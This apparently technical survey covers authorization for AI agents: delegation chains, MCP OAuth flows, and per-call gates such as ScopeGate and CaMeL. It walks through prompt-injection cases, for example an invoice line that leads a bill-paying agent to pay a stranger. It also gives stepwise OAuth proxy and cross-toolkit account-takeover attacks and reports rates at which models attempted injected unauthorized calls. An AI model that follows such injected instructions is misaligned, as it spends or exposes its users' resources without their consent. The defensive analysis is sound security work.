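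Before taking the intersection, Tallam's system removes any expired permissions. It then checks the proposed action's arguments and what the agent has done earlier in the session. It uses the permissions each participant had at the time of delegation, not their current ones. If Alder dismissed the clerk at noon, an agent the clerk had started at eleven could continue until its delegation expired. Tallam requires every delegation to have an expiry time no later than that of the delegation before it.

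The recipient of an ordinary exchanged token can't apply this rule because it must ignore the earlier actors. Instead, the authorization server can calculate the intersection at each exchange and put the result in the "scope" claim. The database then enforces the limit without examining the chain.

For audits, Tallam's system records each decision, the whole chain behind it, and the policy rules that produced it. Each record carries a signature and a link to the others, so an investigator can detect changes and deletions. In tests of a prototype, the limit held in every trial and each decision took a few microseconds. These tests covered the policy engine, not a complete system with a live agent.

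The rule also doesn't account for the text a sub-agent returns to the orchestrator. Suppose the sub-agent reads an invoice containing a malicious instruction and repeats the instruction in its report. If the orchestrator follows the instruction and edits an invoice, the chain for that action includes only the clerk and the orchestrator, who may both edit. The sub-agent is no longer in the chain. Stack inspection has the same gap, since it doesn't check code that has already finished running.

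### When an agent must do what its user cannot

The main objection to the intersection is that many useful agents exist to do things their users can't. Alder's clerk isn't allowed to read the company's budget but may need to know whether a purchase fits within it. An agent limited to the clerk's permissions couldn't find out.

Gallo considers it impractical to forbid services from holding their own authority, and proves that a system that allows this can prevent confused deputies only if it takes into account the request that caused each action.

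Gallo's distinction between performing an action and causing it suggests an answer to the objection. Alder can give the clerk and both agents permission to "check a purchase against the budget". A budget service then reads the file with its own authority and returns yes or no. The intersection of the clerk's and agents' permissions now includes running the check, but not reading the file.

Each of these permissions needs careful design, because yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. A clerk who can check any amount could find a budget of up to a million euros, to the nearest euro, in 20 questions by halving the possible range each time. The budget service could prevent this by accepting only amounts from real purchase orders and limiting how many the clerk may check.

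### Acting as a user or as itself

An agent doesn't have to make the same choice for every tool. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, describes a company's agent that serves many employees and calls four servers:

| Server | Whose authority the call uses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | The employee who asked | The agent should find only what that employee could read |
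| Company email | The employee who approved the message | The agent only drafts the message, and other software sends it after approval |
| BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | The agent | Its tasks use a fixed set of tables |
| A vendor's ticketing system | The employee who asked | Only the employee can grant access to their account there |

If the agent used its own account everywhere, each server would receive all the employees' requests from one caller. With Stevens's design, the documents server can enforce and log each employee's access, and an attacker who takes control of the agent finds no email token. BigQuery can't distinguish between employees, so its tables should contain only data that everyone who uses the agent may see. Stevens acknowledges that anyone who controls the company's backend, the software between the employees and the agent, can act as recently active employees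 at the company's servers.

A shared agent must keep its users' tokens separate. Stevens's backend ties each session to the tenant and user IDs from the employee's sign-in, and supplies the token for the documents server along with the question. The model doesn't choose among employees' tokens, so a prompt injection can't make it pick a different one.

Separate tokens don't protect information once the agent has read it. Suppose Alder's owner and clerk share a chat with an agent, and the owner asks for the total of last month's salaries. The agent reads the figures with the owner's authority, passing every access check, and posts the total where the clerk can see it. To prevent the leak, the agent would have to reply privately or use only permissions that everyone in the chat shares. An agent that remembers earlier conversations can leak information in the same way, so its memory needs similar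 restrictions.

Even an agent that always acts for users needs its own identity, so that administrators can identify it in logs and stop it. Surapani and colleagues recommend registering each agent with an owner, a purpose and a list of permitted tools. The agent's record then moves through four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. Keeping the records of retired agents helps investigators interpret old logs. Adding a tool should require a new approval, because an agent approved to read a calendar can do much more once it can send email. The identity alone should grant little access. The agent uses it to prove which program it is, and gets authority for a particular action only after the user, the policy and the proposed call are checked.

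### What popular frameworks provide

Developers often build groups of agents with frameworks, which supply the code that runs agents and connects them to tools. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three of these and the authorization rules of MCP. They assumed that an attacker completely controls the model's output, then asked whether the default settings would stop four failures:

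- a confused deputy;
- use of a stolen token;
- an agent gaining permissions beyond its task;
- a compromised sub-agent reaching beyond its task.

They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and assessed MCP from its specification of 28 July 2026. The three frameworks stopped none of the failures by default. MCP offered partial protection against stolen tokens, because it ties each token to one server, and none against the others. Dantuluri and Sundi also checked for eight features:

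| Feature | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Absent | Partial |
| Delegation that can only narrow authority | Absent | Absent |
| Credentials tied to their holder | Absent | Partial |
| Short-lived credentials | Absent | Present |
| Automatic replacement of keys | Absent | Partial |
| Prompt revocation | Absent | Partial |
| A complete, tamper-evident log | Absent | Absent |
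| Access decisions made outside the model | Absent | Partial |

Some of the MCP ratings are uncertain because a second table in the paper, which compares standards, rates key replacement, revocation and logs differently. The results for the frameworks show missing defaults, not flaws in advertised features. None of the three is advertised as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks.

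Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. At each delegation, it issues a short-lived token that has narrower permissions than the last and is tied to the receiving agent. It checks every tool call without using the model. The broker stopped all four failures in their tests and 11 attacks on its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

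They also measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach in 2,000 randomly generated cases with 8,100 possible actions. With a shared bearer token it could reach all 8,100, and with the broker it could reach an average of 1.5. This difference comes largely from the set-up, because the shared token permitted everything and the average assigned task was 1.5 actions in size. The result is still useful because it shows that, with the broker, the sub-agent's reach didn't grow with the size of the system, though it could still misuse the one or two actions it had.

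The tests involved no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't added the broker to any of the frameworks or released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They compared existing standards and found none that supplies all eight features. Token exchange, for example, can record the chain but only partly ensures that authority narrows.

### What remains unmet

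Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and proposed seven requirements for authorizing agents. The first of the two main gaps they identify is runtime enforcement, which means reliably checking each tool call just before it takes effect. Cloud providers can already restrict which APIs an agent may call, but those controls can't determine whether a given call serves the task a particular user set.

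The other gap is the lack of a limit on what an agent can learn by combining permitted reads. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone. The 20 budget questions are a simple case, since each is harmless alone but together they reveal the figure. Narrow tokens don't prevent this, because every request stays within its permissions. Surapani and colleagues list possible approaches, such as tracking where data came from and limiting the number of queries, but found no settled solution.

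Their review is not systematic and includes many preprints. They caution that the proposals for narrowing authority at every delegation come from a few early sources and are not yet a consensus.

### A negative test

The tester first confirms that Alder's clerk can edit a test invoice and that the orchestrator can edit it for the clerk. Otherwise, a later refusal might only mean that one of them lacked permission. The orchestrator then delegates read access to the sub-agent, which must be able to read the invoice. Each of these attempts to change it must fail:

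- The sub-agent sends an edit with its read-only token.
- The sub-agent asks the authorization server to exchange that token for one with the scope "invoices.write".
- The sub-agent sends an edit with its own credential and no token for the clerk.

The tester should send these requests from a script that runs with the sub-agent's credentials. If the tester only asked the model to edit the invoice, the model might decline, and the permission check would not be tested.

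## Connecting an agent to tools

Dantuluri and Sundi credited MCP with partial protection against stolen tokens because it ties each token to one server. That tie depends on several programs working correctly, and they may come from companies that have had no dealings with one another. For example, a desktop assistant may need mid-task access to a company's file store where it has never been registered.

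Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches files, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that calls them. MCP makes authorization optional. The authorization rules cover servers that clients reach over the web, while a server on the user's computer should take its credentials from its environment.

### From a refusal to a token

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store. The store is a remote MCP server, here at mcp.example.com, and the assistant has no token for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision dated 28 July 2026, sets out the exchange:

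1. The client sends its request without a token. The MCP server refuses with status 401 and gives the address of a metadata file.
2. The client fetches this file, which lists the authorization servers that the MCP server trusts, and chooses one.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata.
4. The client identifies itself to the authorization server.
5. The client records the authorization server's issuer identifier and sends the user there, naming mcp.example.com in the resource parameter.
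6. The user approves, and the browser returns to the client with a code. The response should also contain the issuer identifier, as "iss".
7. The client compares "iss" with the issuer it recorded.
8. The client exchanges the code for an access token, naming mcp.example.com again.
9. The client repeats its first request with the token, which it must also send with every later request.

The refusal in the first step might look like this:

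```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

If the refusal contains no address, the client tries standard locations on the same host. In step 3, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to check that the metadata's issuer matches the address it fetched, as in the remedy for audience injection.

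These steps make the client fetch URLs that somebody else chose. If the client runs on a cloud machine, a malicious MCP server can point it to 169.254.169.254, the address where cloud machines get their credentials. The client may then leak the response through its error messages. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends requiring HTTPS, blocking private network ranges and applying the same checks to redirects.

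The client also protects the code in transit with a method called PKCE. The client generates a random secret, sends a hash of it in step 5 and sends the secret itself in step 8, so someone who intercepts only the code can't exchange it.

The MCP server must check on every request that the token was issued for it, and answer 401 if it wasn't. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should answer 403 and name the scope it needs. The client then requests a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This spares the user repeated approvals, but it works against attenuation. An assistant that reads a presentation and later deletes a draft ends up with a token that allows both actions.

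### When the authorization server ignores the audience

According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the resource parameter binds a token to its audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it, and McGuinness and colleagues found that some servers ignore it.

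If an authorization server gives every token the same general audience, an MCP server must still reject any token that doesn't name it as the audience, unless it can verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient. An MCP server that strictly enforces the audience check would then refuse all its users, and its developers would be tempted to turn the check off.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes bug reports of both audience mismatches during validation and servers that forwarded tokens without verifying them. In one project, a mismatched claim made validation fail and blocked requests. An engineer should therefore inspect a real token from the chosen authorization server before relying on the token's audience.

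### What changed after 2025

MCP's authorization rules have changed in every revision so far. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the first four versions, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the fifth:

| Revision | Main rules for authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
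| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 and PKCE, with dynamic client registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Mandatory resource parameter, audience check and server metadata file |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred, with dynamic registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Mandatory check of any "iss" value, client credentials tied to one issuer, dynamic registration deprecated |

In dynamic client registration, a client sends its details to an authorization server and immediately receives an ID. No administrator has to approve the registration, which suits agents that find new servers as they work. But Dissanayaka points out that the authorization server has to keep a record for every client that registers. Attackers can also register without approval.

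A client metadata document replaces the registration with a file that the client's developer publishes. The file's address serves as the client's ID:

```json
{
  "client_name": "Board Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/assistant.json"
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the ID in the file exactly matches the file's address. The browser will deliver the code to the return address in the client's request, so the server must also check that the file lists that address. An attacker can't add a return address to the assistant's file without being able to publish files at app.example.com.

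The protection is weaker for programs on a user's computer. The return address 127.0.0.1 means "this computer", so another program on the same computer could use the assistant's ID and wait for the code at that address. The document can't prevent this. The authorization server must show the user the return address's host name and should add a warning.

Dynamic registration still works with older authorization servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) allows its removal no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Until then, a client should use details it registered in advance if it has them, otherwise a metadata document, and dynamic registration only if neither is available.

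A client must now store any credentials it receives from an authorization server under that server's issuer identifier. If an MCP server's metadata file changes to list a different authorization server, the client must register with the new server. Otherwise, anyone who could alter the file could make the client send its secret to a server they chose.

The new issuer check is for mix-up attacks. In a mix-up attack, one of the authorization servers that a client uses is malicious, and it tricks the client into sending it a code from an honest one. The client's response depends on whether the authorization server's metadata promises an "iss" value:

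| Metadata promises "iss" | Response contains "iss" | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | **Continue** |

In the last row, the client has nothing to compare. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers expect a later revision to require authorization servers to include "iss". According to the protocol's official site, the comparison also gives no protection if the client recorded the expected issuer from an unvalidated source.

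According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision also removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping basket gives the agent a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. This creates a new opening for a confused deputy, because a server that acts on any handle it receives would open one user's basket for another user who guessed the handle. The server should store each basket under both the handle and the user's ID, and take the ID from the verified token.

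### Two paths to the same file

Suppose the MCP server keeps no files itself and calls the file store's own API at files.example.com. It can reach the presentation in two ways:

| Stage | Incorrect path | Correct path |
|---|---|---|
| Audience of the client's token | files.example.com | mcp.example.com |
| MCP server's check | None | Audience must be mcp.example.com |
| Token that the MCP server sends to the file store | **The client's token** | A second token, with the audience files.example.com |
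| File store's check | Passes | Passes |

Both paths return the presentation and pass the file store's audience check, but one of them, token passthrough, is incorrect. It requires the MCP server to accept a token meant for another service, so the server can't distinguish a token its own client obtained from one stolen elsewhere. A thief with a file-store token could relay requests through the MCP server to hide their origin.

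An honest client can also go straight to the file store, as the front end can with the clerk's token, and skip the MCP server's request limits and monitoring. The file store may also rely on the MCP server to have validated the token. The protocol's maintainers argue against passthrough even for a server that only relays requests, because it may need its own controls later, and these are easier to add if the server has had its own tokens from the start.

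In the correct design, the MCP server becomes an OAuth client of the file store. It can get a second token, for the file store, through token exchange or by sending the user to the file store's authorization server for approval.

A server that obeys the ban on token passthrough has its own credentials for the file store, and an attacker can still get the server to use them for the wrong client. Dissanayaka therefore goes too far in calling the ban a direct structural defence against confused deputies and saying that it keeps authority from leaking sideways through the chain.

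### The proxy that reuses a consent

An MCP server that connects many clients to another company's API is a proxy. Model Context Protocol describes an attack on such proxies that requires all four of these conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the other company's authorization server, whichever MCP client is calling.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically and gives each its own ID.
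- After the user's first approval, the other company's authorization server sets a cookie in the browser and skips its consent page from then on.
- The proxy doesn't get the user's consent for each MCP client before sending the user to that authorization server.

Suppose Alder's owner uses a proxy to reach the file store, and the proxy's fixed ID there is "mcp-proxy". The attack runs as follows:

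1. The owner connects an honest assistant through the proxy. The file store's authorization server asks whether mcp-proxy may read the files, the owner approves, and the server sets its cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client at the proxy, with a return address at attacker.com.
3. The attacker sends the owner a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. The owner clicks, and the browser reaches the file store's authorization server with a request from mcp-proxy.
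5. The authorization server finds its cookie and sends the proxy a code without showing a page.
6. The proxy exchanges this code for a file-store token. It then issues a code of its own and sends it to attacker.com.
7. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an MCP token and reads the owner's files through the proxy.

Every token in this attack has the correct audience, and the proxy never forwards one. The owner meant to approve the honest assistant, but the file store's authorization server recorded the approval for mcp-proxy, the only client it could identify. That approval then also covered the attacker's client.

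The proxy can prevent this attack by recording consent for each pair of user and client. When the owner clicks the attacker's link, the proxy finds no approval for the owner and the new client, so it shows its own consent page. The page must name the client, the permissions and the return address. The attacker can't exploit the cookie at this stage, because the browser hasn't yet reached the file store's authorization server.

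A careless implementation can bring the flaw back. If the proxy's consent cookie records that the user agreed but not which client they approved, it also covers the attacker's client. The proxy also uses a random value, called state, to match each returning browser to the request it started. It must not set the cookie for this value until the user has approved, or an attacker could craft a request that bypasses the consent page.

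Würtele and colleagues describe the same attack on any broker that stands between applications and an authorization server. Their version needs a malicious application that uses the broker, registered by any method. Replacing dynamic registration with metadata documents therefore won't protect a proxy, since an attacker can publish a document too.

They also allow another remedy, in which each application has its own registration at the outside authorization server. The user then sees at most one consent page, while consent at the broker can require two. But someone must register every application at every authorization server, which is a lot of work for a broker that connects to many services.

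### Platforms that confuse two connections

Agent platforms and workflow services often hold a user's connections to many tools, and some let outsiders add their own tools. This allows an attack in which the platform mistakes a code from an honest tool for one from the attacker's tool. Würtele and colleagues call it cross-toolkit OAuth account takeover, where a toolkit is a set of tools that share a sign-in configuration.

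Suppose Alder's owner has connected the file store to such a platform, and an attacker has added a weather tool:

1. The owner starts connecting the weather tool. The platform records "weather" in the owner's session and sends the browser to the attacker's authorization server with a state value.
2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the file store's authorization server. The new request has the platform's genuine client ID and return address for the file store, but keeps the state value from the weather connection.
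3. The owner approved the platform earlier, so the file store's authorization server may issue a code without asking again.
4. The browser brings the code to the platform. The state value is valid, and the session says "weather".
5. The platform sends the file store's code to the weather tool's token endpoint, which belongs to the attacker.
6. The attacker starts connecting the file store to their own account on the platform and inserts the stolen code. The platform exchanges it and links the owner's files to the attacker's account.

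The attacker usually needs the last step because only the platform has the client secret to exchange the code.

To prevent the attack, the platform must give each connection its own return address and compare that address with the session before it exchanges a code. In step 4, the code arrives at the file store's address while the session records "weather", so the platform must stop. Separate addresses don't help without the comparison. If many companies share the platform and tool identifiers are not unique across them, the identifier must also include the company.

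MCP's issuer check can replace this comparison only if the platform looks up each authorization server's addresses from its issuer identifier. Many platforms instead let developers enter the addresses by hand. An attacker could then enter an honest server's address for sign-in and their own address for exchanging codes.

A platform that relies only on the return address is also open to the reverse attack. The attacker's server sends the browser back to the file store's return address with a code for the attacker's own files. The platform then links the owner's account to the attacker's storage, and anything the agent saves for the owner goes there. The same comparison also stops this attack.

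*Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how common these errors were on 18 popular platforms for workflow automation, voice assistants and smart homes. Eleven were vulnerable to account takeover and another five to the reverse attack. The vulnerable platforms included some from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On nine platforms, a victim only had to click a link for an attack to succeed. The sample consists of well-known products, so it doesn't give a rate for smaller ones, but it shows that large security teams had missed the problem.

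*Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the team's next study, found that eight providers of connections for AI agents failed to isolate their customers from one another. One was Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which used a single return address for every customer and tool. An attacker could open an account, add a malicious tool and collect codes belonging to another customer's users. Amazon gave each connection a unique return address and now enforces the match between the connection and its address.

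The study also found 40 vendors vulnerable to a simpler attack. The attacker starts connecting a file store to their own account on a platform, then sends the unfinished request to the victim as a link. The victim completes it, and the platform attaches the victim's files to the attacker's account. PKCE and comparing connections don't prevent this, because the request involves the right tool but the wrong user. The platform has to confirm that the same user started and finished the request. Of the 27 Android apps the team checked, 23 had this flaw.

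### What deployed servers require

Two surveys from 2026 measured how many MCP servers on the public internet require authorization. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices:

| Requirement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

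Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found 640 servers through eleven sources in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Of the servers tested, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which includes servers with fixed keys because they also lack OAuth. The two surveys found their servers in different ways, and servers that let a stranger test them may be less likely to use OAuth. The population also changes quickly, since 41.6% of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round were gone three days later.

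Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Dynamic registration was flawed in 96.6% of the servers. For example, some let an anonymous stranger register any return address. But the researchers tested only servers that supported dynamic registration, so this figure doesn't describe OAuth servers in general. Of the 119 servers, 81 also connected to another service on the user's behalf, which makes the proxy attack possible.

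Neither survey's figures show how many servers check a token's audience. Zhou and colleagues tested for nine flaws, but a missing audience check was not among them, so a server could have none of the nine and still accept a token meant for another service. Engineers have to test whether their own servers check the audience.

### Negative tests

The tester checks the MCP server with two tokens from the same authorization server. Both have the same user and scope, but one is issued for mcp.example.com and the other for files.example.com. A request with the first token must retrieve a test file. The MCP server must refuse the second token with status 401, even though the file store would accept it. The tester then points the MCP server at a stand-in for the file store that records incoming tokens, and repeats the first request. The recorded token must differ from the one the client sent.

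To test the proxy, the tester approves one client and confirms that it can read the file. In the same browser, the tester then opens an authorization link for a second client with a different return address. The proxy must show a consent page that names the second client. If the tester declines, the proxy must not send an authorization code to that client's address.

For a platform with many tools, the tester connects an honest tool, then adds a second tool whose authorization server redirects the browser to the honest tool's authorization server with the state value unchanged. When the tester connects the second tool, the platform must stop with an error and must not send an authorization code to that tool's token endpoint.

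## Authorizing an agent's tool calls

An agent can present the right token to the right server and still do something its user never wanted. Suppose Alder's owner has an agent that reads supplier invoices and pays bills when asked. Today the owner asks only for a summary of the month's invoices. One of them, from a stranger, contains a line telling the reader to send 900 euros to account 999 before finishing the summary, and the agent calls its payment tool. The earlier remedies give these results:

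| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Issuer, tenant and subject | The token is genuine and represents Alder's owner |
| Audience | The token is for the payment service |
| Sender | The agent holds the right key |
| Scope | The token permits payments |
| Chain of delegation | The owner and the agent may both make payments |
| Whether the owner wanted this payment | **Nobody checks** |

In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to OAuth's broad permissions and propose that submitting a task should authorize only the operations the task implies, such as transferring $100 to Bob. OAuth's structured requests could describe that one transfer, but something other than the agent would still have to decide whether the transfer is part of the task.

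### An old failure in a new kind of deputy

The stranger had no right to spend Alder's money, so they named a target and got a program with that right to spend it. The user at Tymshare exploited Hardy's compiler in the same way. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on text returned by a tool with the authority of the person at the top of the delegation chain. They recommend keeping one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where information came from. A mailbox belongs in both records because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it.

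The stranger's request, unlike the compiler's file name, arrives as data inside an invoice that the agent was asked to summarize. The agent's response is also probabilistic. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time somebody named it, but a model may ignore the stranger's request in one run and follow it in the next, or follow it only after the stranger rewords it. If an engineer sees the model refuse ten times, that is evidence of how it tends to behave, but no rule guarantees that it will refuse the eleventh attempt.

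Whether an instruction is an attack can depend on its source, so searching for suspicious wording isn't enough. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file, which is ordinary when it comes from a user tidying up and an attack when it comes from a web page. They define indirect prompt injection by two conditions: the agent follows an instruction from a source without authority, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

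### Choosing tools and authorizing calls

Developers commonly limit an agent by choosing which tools it can see. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating, where "capability" means an available tool, not one of Hardy's unforgeable references. Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether a specific tool call is allowed with its actual arguments. Gating would protect Alder if it hid the payment tool, but an agent that pays bills needs that tool. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't help much either, because account 999 is a well-formed account number.

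In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public code of three toolkits. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a default check that examines the argument values of the model's tool call before the call takes effect and refuses the call if they fail.

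| Toolkit | Default limits | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool must exist, and the arguments usually must have the right format | Whether the values are authorized |
| LlamaIndex | The tool must exist | Whether the values are authorized |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The developer's list of permitted actions and the scope of the Stripe key | Whether this amount, customer or redirect address is authorized |

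None of them had such a check. LangChain lets developers attach code that observes each call, but that code can't block the call through its return value. Developers can add human approval in LangChain and LlamaIndex, so the findings concern defaults, as Dantuluri and Sundi's did. Mellafe Zuvic does not present the findings as vulnerabilities. The audit didn't cover any checks that Stripe's remote server may perform.

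### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and its tools. It applies five rules in order:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value on that argument's list.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number from zero to a set limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the operation, so that a repeat can't pass as a new request.
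5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check, and treats an error as a refusal.

In the demonstration, a merchant's agent has a tool that changes the account into which sales are paid. The merchant's policy lists one verified account, acct_MERCHANT_001. A compromised model proposes this call:

```python
update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")
```

The tool is in the policy, so the call passes the scope check. The account isn't on the list, so ScopeGate refuses at the authorization check and the tool never runs. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through LangChain's normal route, the account changed. With a few variations, and a policy that requires a key for both tools, the checks give these results:

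| Proposed call | Scope | Authorization | Money | Idempotency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out to acct_ATTACKER_999 | Pass | **Fail** | Not reached | Not reached | Refused |
| Pay out to acct_MERCHANT_001, with a key | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass | Allowed |
| Pay out to acct_MERCHANT_001, without a key | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | **Fail** | Refused |
| Refund an amount that is "not a number" | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Not reached | Refused |
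| Call a tool missing from the policy | **Fail** | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Refused |

The refund row comes from a bug in an early version of ScopeGate, which let through a refund amount of NaN. NaN is a special value computers use for results that aren't numbers, and any test of whether it exceeds a limit returns false.

The list of accounts must come from outside the model, so that an injected line that changes the account in the proposed call can't also change the list ScopeGate checks it against. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to every part of the policy at every stage, and forbids a model from writing even a first draft.

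### How often models try, and what the gate refused

A companion benchmark measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call when injected text presented it as necessary for the user's task. The average attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models of the kind companies use for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The tests ran in a sandbox, where no data could leak and no money could be paid. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.000 for GPT-4o mini to 0.000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and some flagship models did badly.

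The wording of the injected text had a large effect. In separate paired tests, Mistral Large attempted the dangerous call in 2.7% of trials when the text was crude and in 45.9% when it presented the call as part of the job. For GLM-4.7, the rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. Many test suites use crude injections, which would make these models look much safer than they are.

ScopeGate's own tests gave these results:

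| Test | Unauthorized calls | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared variations, such as altered capitals, look-alike letters and odd amounts | 48 | 0 |
| An attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal, over 40 attempts | 29 | 0 |
| A payment agent running on Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | 10 | 0 |

ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. The payments were simulated, the attacking model had only 40 attempts (nine malformed and two harmless), and newer models have since replaced many of those in the benchmark. The same person wrote the attacks, the policy and the gate. But ScopeGate's decisions don't depend on chance, so if it refuses an account once, it will refuse it every time, and the tests mainly serve to find programming errors like the one with NaN.

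A more serious limit is that the policy doesn't take the owner's task into account. Suppose Cedar, a supplier on Alder's approved list, puts a line in its invoice telling the agent to pay at once. The owner asked only for a summary, but the call passes every check because the account is verified and the amount is below the ceiling. To refuse it, the system must track either where the instruction to pay came from or what the current task requires.

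### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, settles what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. When the program needs facts from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns structured data such as a supplier's name and an amount.
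3. The system labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

For the owner's request, the program fetches the invoices, extracts a few facts from each and writes a summary. The program has no payment step, and the text of an invoice can't add one. If the owner had asked the agent to pay Cedar, the program would include a payment, and a forged invoice could supply the wrong account number. Separating the two models doesn't prevent that, but the label on the account number shows that it came from the invoice, so the policy can refuse it.

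Accounts of CaMeL's performance conflict. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while completing a comparable number of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack with its policies on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the MiMo-v2.5 model. The rerun suggests that CaMeL's security depends heavily on its policies, so a task-completion figure means little unless it was measured with them on.

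Some attacks can succeed even when the system's design is sound. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a document that the attacker controls. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems left much the same small group of cases unsolved, including this one, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. A label can show that the account number came from the document, but that doesn't reveal an attack, because the user told the agent to take the payment details from there.

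CaMeL's labels can also be wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter may mark a value as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it. For example, a program might set "urgent" to false and change it to true only if an invoice is marked urgent. If the invoice isn't marked urgent, the program skips the change and "urgent" keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the invoice. Rajani and colleagues' yes-or-no attack relies on the same kind of influence.

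Giving one label to everything a model has read would be simpler, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that the label soon becomes too restrictive. After the agent reads one stranger's invoice, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including an account number the owner typed. FIDES, another information-flow system, avoids this by storing untrusted content in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading their contents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports that the system performed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely with a "modest loss in utility".

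TACIT makes the check before the program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) explains that the agent writes its plan in the programming language Scala, and the compiler verifies that a function handling secret data can't print it, save it or send it over a network. TACIT's agents can use the full language, whereas CaMeL's restricted Python doesn't let programs define their own functions.

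### Setting permissions for each task

Permission-based designs leave the agent's planning alone and restrict the calls it can make.

**Progent.** Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a model to write a policy for each task. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy then changes as the agent learns more:

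| What the agent has learned | Proposed policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Search for that email | Starting policy |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also read emails, look up Slack details and post to Slack | Expansion, which needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Post only to "alice" | Narrowing, which takes effect at once |
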